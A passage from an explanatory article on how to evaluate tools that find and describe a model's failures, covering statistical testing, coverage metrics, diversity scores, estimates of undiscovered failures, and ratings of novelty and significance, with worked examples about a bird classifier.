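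The discovery stage is the main reason the power is low. With ten properties and 200 decoys, a real pattern passes on its own only if at most two decoys match it. In a set of 80 examples, this requires an observed lift of roughly 28 points, and the true gap must be larger for the pattern to pass reliably. The LongBench v2 design is stricter because one matching decoy is enough to reject a lone pattern.

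An evaluator can estimate the necessary sample size beforehand. For the holdout stage, *Measurement Under Selection* gives the approximation

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

Here δ is the true lift, c the minimum lift required, p₀ the error rate outside the group, and π the group's share of the examples. z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing and 1.28 for 90%. For example, if the true lift is 15 points over an error rate of 40% and the minimum is 10 points, the holdout set needs about 640 examples to give a group that makes up half of the data a 90% chance of passing. The discovery stage needs roughly as many, so an audit with an 80% chance of passing both stages needs about 1,300 examples. If the group makes up a tenth of the data, the audit needs about 3,600.

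A pattern with a true lift below the 10-point minimum becomes less likely to pass the holdout check as the sample grows, because the measured lift tends to be closer to the true lift. A pattern with a true lift of exactly 10 points passes about half the time, however large the sample. Evaluators should therefore set the minimum well below the smallest lift they care about, and publish how small a lift their audit could have detected.

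### Fixing the candidates before seeing the errors

All these corrections assume that nobody used the test errors to write the descriptions. A shuffled decoy shows how high a lift can be when the labels are unrelated to the errors. If a language model writes a description to fit the discovery errors, the description will have a high lift even if those errors share only accidental features. The decoys weren't written to fit the errors, so the comparison is unfair. JANUS therefore requires that any errors used to propose descriptions come from a third set of examples, outside both the discovery and holdout sets. The drawback is that JANUS can't find a failure that nobody has proposed.

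Rewording a description after a test causes the same problem. Suppose "birds in forests" narrowly fails on the holdout images, and the evaluator changes it to "birds in dense forests" and retests it on the same images. The evaluator chose the second description partly because of the holdout errors, and the number of tests no longer reflects how many options they considered. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to reuse a holdout set many times without overfitting to it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes limiting what an analyst can learn from the set by returning only a yes or no for each hypothesis.

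When the model under test can answer new questions on demand, the evaluator can check reported patterns against new answers. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) tested five methods in which a language model investigates another model and reports patterns, such as which recipes come out longer in French than in English. None of the methods ran statistical tests. The researchers retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated how many were false. On text tasks, the false share averaged 27% for the best method and 93% for the worst, which asked the model about its own behaviour. On image tasks, it ranged from 51% to 67%.

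They then reserved half of each method's queries for retesting its findings, using a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure based on e-values. An e-value measures evidence on a scale where the average is at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. Evaluators can multiply e-values from successive rounds of queries, and the procedure remains valid when descriptions overlap. With a target of 10%, the share of false discoveries fell to 2% or less on text tasks and to 7–19% on image tasks. Madras and colleagues suggest that the cases above the target may come from descriptions too poorly specified to test. Retesting also cut true discoveries by 36% on average, because it left fewer queries for the search and rejected some real patterns.

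Their own method, DISCO, recovers much of this loss by testing candidates as it searches and adjusting the final threshold for the number tested. In one version, the component that chooses the next candidate receives only a rough indication of the evidence so far, never the model's answers. On text tasks, DISCO made an average of 7.1 true discoveries per run, compared with 3.0 for the best of the retested methods. An evaluator with a fixed collection of bird photographs can't request new evidence, so before the search begins they must set aside separate images for proposing, selecting and confirming descriptions.

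## Measuring how many of the failures were found

A tool can submit only true descriptions and still miss most of a model's failures, so an evaluator also has to measure coverage. Papers use "coverage" for several quantities. In the bird example, suppose the known failures are waterbirds on land and birds at dusk. A tool puts 30 misclassified photographs into one group and describes them as "birds in forests", which is true of 24 of them. In the whole test set, the phrase fits 80 images, including 25 of the 100 errors.

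| Quantity | What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure coverage | Known failures that the tool named | 0 or 1 of 2, depending on the matching rule |
| Error coverage | Errors that fit at least one description | 25 of 100 |
| Fit | Images in the tool's group that its description fits | 24 of 30 |

The same output could therefore have a coverage of 0%, 25%, 50% or 80%. Only failure coverage requires an answer key. The key may omit real failures, and the coverage score is no more reliable than the key.

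### Errors covered and excess errors

The forest does not explain all 25 errors. The classifier gets 10% of all images wrong, so 80 average images would contain 8 errors. The excess is 17:

excess errors = errors in the group − (images in the group × overall error rate)

The excess is weighted relative accuracy multiplied by the number of test images. Error coverage can be badly misleading when used without the performance gap. The 100 dusk images contain 25 of the 100 errors, so "a bird photographed in daylight" fits the other 900 images and covers 75 errors. Its error coverage is almost twice that of "a waterbird photographed on land", which covers 40. But at the average error rate, 900 images would contain 90 errors, so the daylight description has an excess of −15, which means the classifier does better than average in daylight.

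When scoring a list of descriptions, the evaluator should count each image once, even if it fits several descriptions. Suppose 60 of the 80 forest images show waterbirds on land, these 60 include 24 of the 25 forest errors, and none of the dusk images show waterbirds on land.

| List | Images that fit | Errors covered | Excess errors | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.33 |
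| Waterbirds on land, birds in forests | 120 | 41 | 29 | 0.32 |
| Waterbirds on land, birds at dusk | 200 | 65 | 45 | 0.50 |

The last column treats each list as a single description, with its parts joined by "or". "Birds in forests" adds one new error and 20 new images, which is slightly worse than adding 20 images at random. Adding up the descriptions' separate figures would not show this, because it would give 65 errors for both of the longer lists.

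Even a perfect tool may not reach full error coverage with useful descriptions, because some errors, such as the 35 outside the last list, may have nothing in common.

Zeng and colleagues compare tools at equal list sizes, which also prevents a tool from winning with one tiny, extreme group. In one test, they find the lowest accuracy each tool can reach on the problems that fit a list, when at least N problems must fit. They repeat this for every N up to the size of the test set and plot the results as a curve. A tool with a lower curve finds weaker areas of the same size. In the bird example, the curve would pass through 60% accuracy at 100 images and 67.5% at 200. A second curve shows the average accuracy across the descriptions in a list as the minimum number of descriptions rises from 1 to 20.

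EvalTree had the lowest curves in its own paper's tests on the mathematics benchmark MATH and on WildChat10K, a set of real requests to chatbots. The tests used small open-weight models from 2024. They measure how weak a model is in the reported areas, but it could have other weak areas that no tool reported.

### An answer key computed from a list of sentences

To measure failure coverage on a real model, Csurka and colleagues restrict the tool to a fixed list of sentences and test every sentence on the list. They call the task Language-Based Error Explainability (LBEE). The answer key, S*, contains every sentence s that meets their definition of a failure description:

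ω_s < ω_avg − β

Here ω_avg is the model's average performance on all the images, and ω_s is its average on the images that s fits. The default margin β is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the model's per-image performance. For the bird classifier, which scores 1 or 0 on each image, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30, so β is 6 points, whereas Johnson and colleagues required 20. The formula sets no minimum number of matching images, and the tool searches the same images that determine the key. With hundreds of sentences, a few could enter the key by chance.

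The tools in this study divide the images into easy and hard, usually by the model's confidence. They cluster the hard images into 15 groups for a large dataset, or 5 for a single class, and keep three sentences per group. R_i is the set of sentences kept for group i, and R is the set of distinct sentences across all groups.

The hardness ratio is the share of a group's sentences that are in the key:

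HR_i = |R_i ∩ S*| / |R_i|

The Average Hardness Ratio (AHR) is the mean of this over all groups. It is a form of precision.

To compute a group's coverage ratio CR_i, the evaluator finds the share of the group's images that each sentence in R_i fits, then averages these shares. The Average Coverage Ratio (ACR) is the mean of CR_i over all groups. If three sentences fit 16, 10 and 4 of a group's 20 images, the group's coverage ratio is (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.50.

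The combined output gets two scores, a true positive rate and a Jaccard index:

TPR = |R ∩ S*| / |S*|  and  JI = |R ∩ S*| / |R ∪ S*|

The TPR measures only failure coverage, while the Jaccard index also penalizes returned sentences that are not in the key. If a tool returns 12 different sentences, the key has 10, and they share 6, the TPR is 6/10, or 60%, and the Jaccard index is 6/16, or 38%.

Csurka and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the sentences. In one test, they took a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, trained on daytime photographs from European cities in clear weather, and ran it on WildDash 2, a collection of difficult driving scenes. With a list of 74 sentences about objects and conditions, the key had five entries: a tunnel, a bridge, a traffic light, a bus and snow.

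| Method | Sentences chosen for a hard group | Found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TopS | The closest to the group's images | 3 |
| SetDiff | The closest, minus those that also fit the nearest easy group | 4 |
| PDiff | Those whose closeness differs most between the hard and the easy group | 4 |
| FPDiff | As PDiff, but only sentences that fit the hard group well | 3 |

The TPR is thus 60% or 80%, but every method also returned many sentences outside the key, so the Jaccard index was low. All four methods missed the sentence about the bus. The key has only five sentences, so each one changes the TPR by 20 points.

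TopS had the highest ACR across the datasets, as expected, since it picks the sentences that fit best. Its AHR was often low, especially on Indian roads, because a sentence can fit a group perfectly without naming anything the model performs poorly on. On the other metrics, FPDiff was best or close to best for NICO++, and for WildDash 2 with a longer list. No method was clearly ahead on the remaining two driving datasets.

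The results on ACDC, which has scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, show why an evaluator needs the combined scores as well as the averages. TopS had the highest AHR there but the lowest TPR and Jaccard index. Its higher AHR came mainly from sentences about night and evening. AHR counts a correct sentence in every group where it appears, while TPR counts it only once. If a method returned the same three correct sentences about darkness for all 15 groups, and the key had 30 sentences, its AHR would be 100% but its TPR would be 10%.

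The other methods often chose sentences about fog and rain. These sentences were true of the images, but their performance gaps fell just short of the margin, so they counted as errors. Csurka and colleagues suggest treating them as less severe mistakes. An evaluator could also publish the gap for every returned sentence to show how close each one came to the margin.

### What the fixed list costs

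An evaluator using a fixed list can't penalize a tool for missing a failure that isn't on it. The 74 sentences for WildDash 2 come from the dataset's labels and don't mention night. With a list of 148 sentences written by hand, the key for the same model and images includes night, dusk, fog and rain. A tool could therefore find every failure in the shorter list's key without mentioning darkness.

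Making the list longer can also let one failure fill several places in the key. GPT-3.5 generated 1,016 sentences for the same task, including "taken at night", "mesmerizing moonlight" and "spellbound starlight", which fit similar images and have similar scores. The tools could return at most 45 sentences (three for each of 15 groups), and their TPR and Jaccard index fell sharply with the longer list, although AHR and ACR hardly changed. Before scoring, an evaluator should merge sentences that mean the same and count a failure as found if the tool returns any of them.

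The key also depends on the model that decides which images fit. Where exact labels were missing, Csurka and colleagues accepted a match only if two vision-language models, OFA and LLaVA, both output "yes". Compared with the labels for WildDash 2, this rule accepted only 37.7% of the true matches and also accepted 9.5% of the false ones. It was still right 82.9% of the time because most sentences don't fit most images.

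In the bird example, these rates would select about 30 of the 80 images of birds in forests and 87 of the other 920. The classifier's accuracy on this mixture would be 86%, so the measured gap would be 4 points instead of 21. That is below the 6-point margin, so "birds in forests" would drop out of the key, and a tool that correctly reported this failure would lose points. "A waterbird photographed on land" would barely stay in, with a measured gap of 7 points instead of 30. The calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors. NICO++ avoids the problem because its labels record which sentences fit which images.

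### Scoring a list against planted weaknesses

For their test with invented results, Zeng and colleagues wrote ten weaknesses for MATH and ten for WildChat10K, some broad and some narrow. They then generated each result at random, with a lower chance of success on problems that fit one of these weaknesses. They did this three times per benchmark with different settings.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to determine which held-out problems fit each planted weakness and each description. The score was the F1 of the overlap between the two sets of problems. They scored lists of 1 to 20 descriptions from three tools.

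- TextDiff, adapted from the 2022 method of Zhong and colleagues, shows GPT-4o 50 problems that the model failed and 50 that it solved. GPT-4o proposes 20 weaknesses, and the tool keeps those with the lowest performance.
- QualEval sorts the whole benchmark into 20 skills, assigns each problem to two of them, and reports the skills with the lowest performance.
- EvalTree divides the benchmark into skills, sub-skills and so on. It reports a branch if performance there is significantly below a threshold and all of its sufficiently large sub-branches are also weak.

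At most list lengths, EvalTree's F1 was higher than the best F1 that either of the other tools reached at any length. This was true even though TextDiff selected its weaknesses with the same GPT-4o mini labelling that the evaluators used for scoring, so it could avoid descriptions that would score poorly.

An overlap score is based on the number of problems covered, so it can be high even when a list misses most of the weaknesses. Suppose three planted weaknesses apply to 100, 40 and 10 problems, with none in common. A list that names only the largest weakness covers 100 of the 150 problems (67%) but finds only one weakness in three. Its precision is 100%, so its F1 is 0.80. A developer who worries about rare failures also needs to know how many weaknesses were found.

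The invented results may suit some tools more than others. The planted weaknesses are all in particular skills, and EvalTree groups problems by skill before using the results. If a real model failed on long questions in every area of mathematics, no branch of the tree would correspond to that failure. The task is also cleaner than it would be with a real model because the other errors are random, as in Eyuboglu and colleagues' simulated settings.

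Longer lists also cost more to produce with some tools. Language model costs for listing 20 weaknesses on MATH were about 20 times as high with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about 8 times as high with QualEval. EvalTree's cost is the same for any list length because its tree already contains every candidate. Comparing the tools at equal cost would therefore give EvalTree a larger advantage than comparing them at equal length.

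### Duplicates and diversity

A long list of descriptions can contain few distinct findings. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their metrics do not encourage diverse findings. The validity metric scores each description separately, so ten wordings of one true finding all count as valid. This repetition raises the number of discoveries and may raise precision, since rewording a true finding carries little risk of adding a false one.

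One test for duplicates is to count how many new errors each description adds. For example, "birds in forests" added only one error to a list that already had waterbirds on land. This test can also reject a distinct description that fits the same images, such as one about a date stamp, so a person should compare the meanings before removing anything.

Another approach measures how similar the wordings are. The Vendi score estimates how many different items a collection effectively contains. For n descriptions, the evaluator fills an n × n table K with the similarity of each pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

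Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score is n, the number of descriptions, if they are all unrelated and 1 if they are all identical. For example, a list of five might contain three paraphrases of the same idea, with a similarity of 1, and two descriptions unrelated to any other. The eigenvalues are then 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the score is 2.6. It is less than 3, the number of distinct ideas, because one idea takes up most of the list.

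The Vendi score does not depend on whether the descriptions are true, so five unrelated false claims would score 5. If the similarities come from embeddings, opposites such as "on land" and "on water" may count as near-duplicates.

In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the score to evaluate a tool's questions, before any failure description exists. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to generate questions about photographs that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, would answer wrongly. The full reward was also higher for questions that differed from earlier ones in meaning and opening words. They then sorted the questions from all methods into a shared set of skills, such as recognizing signs.

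| How the questioner was prepared | Questions answered wrongly | Vendi score | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2% | 56.3 | 109 |
| ConMe, an existing prompting method | 39.9% | 61.8 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 47.6% | 65.0 | 126 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for diversity | 66.7% | 59.3 | 108 |
| Training on known failures, then reinforcement learning | 50.7% | 85.4 | 109 |

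The questioner with the highest failure rate tested almost the fewest skills in the table. Without a reward for diversity, it reused a few question templates that worked. Choosing a tool by failure rate alone would therefore favour one that repeats the same few failures.

The two measures of breadth also rank the methods differently. Training on known failures first gave by far the highest Vendi score but 17 fewer skills than reinforcement learning alone. Questions can vary widely within a skill, or cover many skills in similar language, so neither number can replace the other.

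The skill count also includes every skill with more than 20 valid questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly. Recognizing clouds, with a failure rate of 16.8%, counts as much as hierarchical reasoning at 61.2%. The count therefore measures how many skills the questions covered, not how many weaknesses they found. Jain and colleagues partly address this by comparing the skills that only one kind of method tested. The two reinforcement-learning methods together tested 11 skills that no other method did, with an average failure rate of about 50%. The other methods tested 6 skills that the reinforcement-learning methods missed, with an average failure rate of about 28%.

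### Counts of discovered failures

Some evaluations have no answer key and report the number of failures found. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that found hundreds of groups of questions on which language models fail, in areas such as legal reasoning, forecasting and cultural politeness. An earlier system, Self-Challenge, produced eight descriptions of failures.

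The method starts with a model's results on an existing benchmark. A second model guesses why the first one fails, writes new questions to test the guess, and keeps those that the first model gets wrong. Software then turns the guesses and questions into short descriptions and merges similar ones. It builds the final list one description at a time, adding the one that most helps a language model predict the collected text, given the descriptions already on the list. A paraphrase of a listed description should add little help, so this step discourages duplicates.

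Comparing hundreds of descriptions with eight still does not measure coverage. One of Self-Challenge's descriptions is "complex counting", which another system might split into counting letters, counting words and counting items in a table. Without a common level of detail, the system that divides failures most finely gets the highest count. The total in the hundreds also combines several domains and models.

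The number of failures found also grows with effort. For cultural politeness, Brown and colleagues extended a run to 160 questions and saw no sign that the questions were becoming easier or less varied, so the search had not run out of failures to find, and the number found depended on when it stopped. About 50 successful questions required roughly a million input tokens. In Jain and colleagues' study, the number of skills tested rose from 78 to 126 to 137 as the questioner asked one, two and four questions per image. Part of that rise may reflect the rule that a skill counts only if it has more than 20 questions.

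Counts are easier to compare if every tool has the same budget and the evaluator plots the number of distinct, confirmed failures against the number of questions asked. If the curve is rising steeply at the end, the tool has probably missed many failures. If it is flat, the tool may have found all the failures, or it may just be searching the same places repeatedly.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

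Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have seen. Two of their methods could also estimate how many failures a model has, although the assumptions are harder to satisfy.

Capture–recapture compares two independent searches. Suppose one tool finds 12 distinct failures and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second tool found half of the first tool's failures. If it found half of all failures, its 10 imply a total of 20. In general,

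estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

The tools found 16 different failures between them, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that one tool is no more likely to find a failure if the other has found it. This is probably false for real tools, because some failures are easy for every tool to find. Suppose a model has 15 easy failures, which each tool finds 80% of the time, and 25 hard ones, which each finds 4% of the time. Each tool would find about 13, with nearly 10 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 18 instead of 40.

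The figures from Jain and colleagues illustrate this danger. At least 117 skills appeared in questions from both kinds of method, 11 appeared only with reinforcement learning, and 6 appeared only without it. The formula would put the number of skills that both missed at 11 × 6 / 117, or less than one. But most of the methods used the same question-writing model and the same 1,000 photographs, and the set of skills came from their own questions, so it could not include a skill that none of them tested.

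The other method uses a single random sample of errors and counts the kinds that appear only once or twice. Suppose people sort the bird classifier's 100 errors and find 40 waterbirds on land, 25 birds at dusk, 15 blurred birds, 4 kinds with two errors each and 12 kinds with one. The share of single errors estimates how often the next error would be of a new kind, here 12/100 or 12%. A lower estimate for the number of unseen kinds, due to the statistician Anne Chao, is

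f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 12² / (2 × 4) = 18

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. At least 18 kinds of failure would then be missing from the list, but together they would cause only about one error in eight. A developer who wants higher average accuracy might stop searching, while one who worries about rare but serious failures should continue.

The result depends on how finely people sort the errors. If they treat a duck on mud, a duck on grass and a duck on a road as three kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise, so they should agree on the level of detail before sorting. The errors must also come from a random sample. The questioners built by Jain and colleagues and Brown and colleagues are designed to avoid repetition, so a failure that appears once in their output may be common.

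A tool can also miss errors because of how it searches. When Csurka and colleagues split images by the model's confidence, errors made with high confidence, often called "unknown unknowns", end up among the easy images, which the tool treats as examples of what the model does well. On ACDC, they also split the images by actual performance. SetDiff, PDiff and FPDiff then found the failures at night, in the evening and at dusk, but missed others that the confidence split had revealed, such as motion blur and rail tracks. The two splits gave nearly the same TPR, even though the methods found different failures.

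An evaluator can check for confident errors by labelling a random sample of images, including those on which the model was confident, and counting the errors that fit no description. The count estimates how many errors the list leaves unexplained on images like those in the sample. If the sample contains no photographs taken at night, neither this check nor the ecologists' two methods can estimate the number of failures on such photographs.

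## Rating novelty, relevance and significance

A description can pass all the earlier tests and still be of little use to its reader. Suppose a park ranger uses the bird classifier and asks under which lighting conditions she can trust its labels. A tool returns three true descriptions. "A bird that is hard to make out" lacks novelty, because anyone would have guessed it. "A waterbird photographed on land" describes a serious failure but lacks relevance, because the ranger asked about light. "A bird lit by a camera flash" answers her question but has little significance if she takes only three such photographs a year. Counting images can't measure these qualities, so evaluators ask people or language models to rate them.

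### The D5 ratings

OpenD5 is the dataset of 675 real problems on which Zhong and colleagues ran D5 in 2023. Each problem includes a written goal that describes who is asking and what they want to know, so a rater can judge whether a description serves that purpose. The problems cover business, social science, the humanities, health and machine learning, including comparisons of two models' errors. The researchers wrote the goals themselves, partly by guessing what experts in each field would care about.

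They rated descriptions from 0 to 2 on three qualities and illustrated each score with an example.

| Quality and goal | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: a student wants to know what writing style makes essays convincing | "argue for abortion" | "use the word 'I'" | "write in first person" |
| Novelty: an airline manager wants to improve flights by comparing bad and good reviews | "contain more negative language" | "complain about the crew members" | "mention a language barrier with the crew members" |
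| Significance: a retailer wants to know what customers like and dislike about a product | "accuses the team pushing out a bad product" | "asks for a more durable product" | "says the wrench is missing" |

Using the word "I" gets a 1 for relevance because it isn't exactly a writing style but does indicate one. Novelty measures how hard the description is to come up with. Raters ask whether they could have thought of it in five minutes, knowing the goal but not having seen the texts. Significance measures how much the user would gain by learning the description for the first time. For example, a retailer who learns that a wrench is missing from the box can add it, but can't tell from "a bad product" what to change.

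Raters assume that each description is true, which keeps the ratings separate from validity. For example, a claim that something travels faster than light would score highly despite being implausible. A high rating is therefore no evidence that a description is correct.

To test whether stating the goal improves the descriptions, Zhong and colleagues sampled 100 OpenD5 problems with different goals. For each problem, they took two hypotheses that text-davinci-003 proposed with the goal in its prompt and two that it proposed without the goal. Three of the paper's authors rated the relevance of all 400 hypotheses without knowing which were which. With the goal, 79% of the hypotheses were fully relevant, 9% indirectly relevant and 12% irrelevant. Without it, 52% were fully relevant, 16% indirectly relevant and 32% irrelevant.

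| Quality | Average with the goal | Average without the goal | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| Novelty | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Significance | 1.56 | 1.05 | 0.46 |

The paper's summary reports a 31% gain in relevance. This appears to be the relative increase in the share of hypotheses that scored above 0, which rose 20 percentage points, from 68% to 88%.

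The gain in relevance is unsurprising, since a model given the topic should stay closer to it. The gains in novelty and significance are more informative, and they appeared in each rater's scores. But raters agreed least about novelty, perhaps because the question is hypothetical. They had already read the hypothesis when they judged whether they could have thought of it, and many ideas seem obvious once stated.

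Zhong and colleagues repeated the relevance ratings with crowdworkers and three language models. The last column compares each rater's scores with the authors' scores for the same hypotheses. A value of 1 would mean that both ranked the hypotheses identically.

| Rater | With the goal | Without the goal | Difference | Rank correlation with the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.48 | – |
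| Crowdworkers | 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Claude v1.3 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Every kind of rater preferred the hypotheses from the prompt that included the goal, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the result is robust. That is reasonable for comparing the two prompts, although the evidence from crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 Turbo is only just significant. The conclusion doesn't extend to individual ratings. The authors' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with one another, but crowdworkers' relevance ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the authors'. A tool that used crowdworkers to choose its most relevant description would therefore often choose one that the authors considered irrelevant.

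These language models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may agree better with people. Zhong and colleagues' ratings aren't a perfect standard either. They point out that they have no research expertise in most of the fields except machine learning, and that reading instructions doesn't make someone a good peer reviewer.

### What a description can be new to

D5's five-minute rule measures whether a description was hard to guess before seeing the data. An evaluator can test this directly by giving people or a language model only the goal and allowing them five minutes' worth of guesses. This is a no-data baseline like the one for documented failures.

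By a stricter standard, a description is novel only if people miss it even when they see the same data. In a preliminary experiment, Zhong and colleagues read five texts from each of two groups and wrote down differences between the groups. They found two to four valid differences per pair of groups. text-davinci-003 found four to six, though about a third of these repeated another in different words. In nearly every case, the model found at least one difference that the people had missed. A description can meet the looser standard but fail this one. Zhong and colleagues count the law F = ma as novel because it is hard to think of before measuring anything, but anyone who plots the measurements may see it at once.

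Developers usually care most about whether a description is new to them. If they are asked "did you know this?" after seeing the result, they tend to overestimate what they knew. A safer method is to show them each description without its result, mixed with descriptions of groups on which the model does well, and ask them to estimate the model's accuracy on each group. For example, if a developer expects 88% on waterbirds on land and 78% on birds at dusk, and the measured values are 60% and 75%, the first description corrects the developer's belief by 28 points and the second by only 3.

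Whether a description is new to the literature depends on how general the claim is. Researchers have known for years that image classifiers can rely on backgrounds, but perhaps nobody knows that a particular classifier still does so after last month's retraining. The general claim matters for a scientific paper, while the specific one matters to the people who run the classifier. A literature search can show that a claim is old but not that it is new, because earlier papers may describe the same failure in other words. Evaluators should therefore record their search terms and when they searched.

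### Clusters that existing benchmarks missed

A description can also be new because existing tests did not reveal the failure. *ProbeLLM* measures this by clustering failures. Its search starts from benchmark questions that a language model answered wrongly. A second model then writes new questions, either on topics the search has not yet covered or as small variations on an earlier question. *ProbeLLM* embeds the text of each failed question together with a description of the error, and groups failures whose embeddings are close together. A language model then describes each group.

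To measure novelty, the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and from five existing benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, and clustered them. Only a small fraction of clusters contained failures from both sources, and many contained failures from ProbeLLM alone.

This separation is unlikely to be chance. If the source of a question made no difference, all ten failures in a cluster of ten would come from the same source only about once in 500 clusters (2 × 0.5^10). But the two sources could separate because their questions reveal different weaknesses, cover different subjects or are worded differently. A language model wrote ProbeLLM's questions, and their wording affects the clustering. The researchers added the error descriptions so that clusters would reflect how the model fails as well as the topic, but the wording still has an effect.

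ProbeLLM's method of varying earlier questions can also create clusters. Suppose a model confuses two chemical units on one benchmark question. That single failure is too isolated to form a cluster. If ProbeLLM generates a dozen versions of the question with different substances, the resulting failures will probably form one, and it may count as new although the benchmark had already exposed the weakness.

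Counting clusters, like counting failures, gives a higher total when weaknesses are divided more finely. When the researchers clustered the sources separately for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the benchmark failures formed 4 clusters averaging 60 members, and ProbeLLM's formed 19 averaging 13. Since both sets contain about 240 clustered failures, the 19 clusters may be more useful for diagnosis, but they aren't evidence of nearly five times as many weaknesses. In a separate comparison of five models, between 32% and 51% of ProbeLLM's failures belonged to no cluster, so any known weaknesses among them can't be counted as shared.

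The groups are fairly stable across clustering settings, which is somewhat reassuring. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so in 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model. But the groups could still reflect subject or style.

An evaluator could test the measure on failures that are certainly not new. The evaluator would use ProbeLLM's question writer to rephrase a sample of benchmark questions, keep the rephrased questions that the model still gets wrong, and cluster them with the originals. If many rephrased questions end up in clusters of their own, the count of new clusters is too high. Another test is to predict the model's accuracy on each new cluster from its existing benchmark results. If the prediction is accurate, the cluster adds little to what the benchmarks already showed.

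People can judge the remaining descriptions. Five computer science students rated ProbeLLM's descriptions for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness, with averages between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5, but did not rate novelty. Evaluators could ask people who know the model well to rate novelty, without telling them whether a description came from a new cluster or a shared one.

### Frequency, severity and repair

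One of ProbeLLM's clusters for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, concerned hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance spectroscopy. This failure may be new to almost everyone, but it matters only to people who use the model for that kind of chemistry. How much a failure matters depends on how often it occurs in use, how much harm each error does, and whether anyone can do something about it.

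Frequency and severity can be combined as

expected harm = excess errors × average harm per error

with excess errors counted as they were for coverage. Consider an invented system that screens 10,000 chest X-rays. It produces 200 extra false alarms on images from portable machines, and each costs a doctor five minutes, or about 17 hours in total. It also misses 10 extra collapsed lungs in patients who have no chest drain yet. The false alarms are 20 times as common, but any of the missed cases could be fatal, so the rarer failure matters more.

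This ranking depends on how the hospital uses the system. If a doctor promptly reads every X-ray anyway, a missed case does little harm and the false alarms may be the bigger problem. Frequencies in the test set can also be misleading, because benchmark builders often include far more rare cases than a hospital sees. Evaluators should estimate frequency from real use and ask the people affected, or those responsible for them, how serious each kind of error is.

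D5's significance rating doesn't account for frequency. "Says the wrench is missing" scores 2 whether one customer in ten complains of it or one in ten thousand. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a finding that news from 2008 discusses the economy more often than news from 2007 would matter far more with a validity of 0.99 than with one of 0.0000001. An evaluator can fix this by showing raters the group's size and error rate when they judge significance.

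The rating does reward descriptions that suggest an action, but a description can suggest one only if a repair is available. One of D5's descriptions compared two language models that decide whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. Among the undermining statements that only one model got right, those that GPT-3 Instruct Curie got wrong were more likely to use "positive or uplifting" language. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Curie may have taken "undermining" to mean negative in tone. If so, a developer might fix the errors by rewording the instruction, which would take minutes to test.

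*ProbeLLM* retrains two models on a mix of questions they had answered correctly and incorrectly, to test whether this repairs their failures. Accuracy rose on a test set of mostly questions the original models got wrong, with the largest gains at about 150 to 200 training examples, and stayed stable on ordinary benchmark questions. This is good evidence that developers can reduce such failures without obvious damage elsewhere. But the test questions came from the same kind of search as the training questions, so the gain may not carry over to questions users ask.

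A failure can be significant even if the model can't be fixed. If retraining doesn't reduce a model's errors on photographs of birds at dusk, a ranger can label the evening photographs by hand. If a hospital can't fix a model that misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, it can stop using the model for those patients. Raters should therefore consider changes in how people use a model as well as changes to the model.

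### Rubric scores and pairwise comparisons

A rater can score each description separately or compare two and choose the better one. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind D5, tested both methods on the same material in *Before the Action*. Their benchmark, HypoArena, concerns scientific and analytical hypotheses, not model failures. Each of its 988 cases is based on a document, such as a research paper or an accident report, from which a language model removed the conclusions. The systems under test propose hypotheses from the remaining facts.

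Under the rubric, a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on up to six qualities. "Inferential insight" (whether a hypothesis is non-obvious) is close to novelty, and "analytical utility" (whether the hypotheses help direct further investigation) is close to significance. In the pairwise method, the judge compares two answers to the same case and rates which, if either, is better and by how much. It compares each pair in both orders, because an answer's position may affect the verdict. A statistical model then converts the verdicts into a rating for each system.

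The researchers ran 15 language models in two modes and included reference hypotheses drawn from the original documents, for a total of 31 entries. Switching from pairwise comparison to rubric scores changed the rank of 28 of them. The average move was 3.4 places and the largest was 10. The reference hypotheses rose from eighth place to first. An evaluator would conclude from the comparisons alone that several models matched the reference, but from the rubric alone that none did.

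Zhong, Jiang and colleagues prefer pairwise comparison for ranking. In the scientific fields, at least 95% of the rubric scores were 4 or higher, which left little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. They also report that pairwise ratings were spread 430 to 725 times as widely as rubric scores, but this means little because the two scales use different units. A wide spread also doesn't show that a ranking is right, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would separate the systems clearly.

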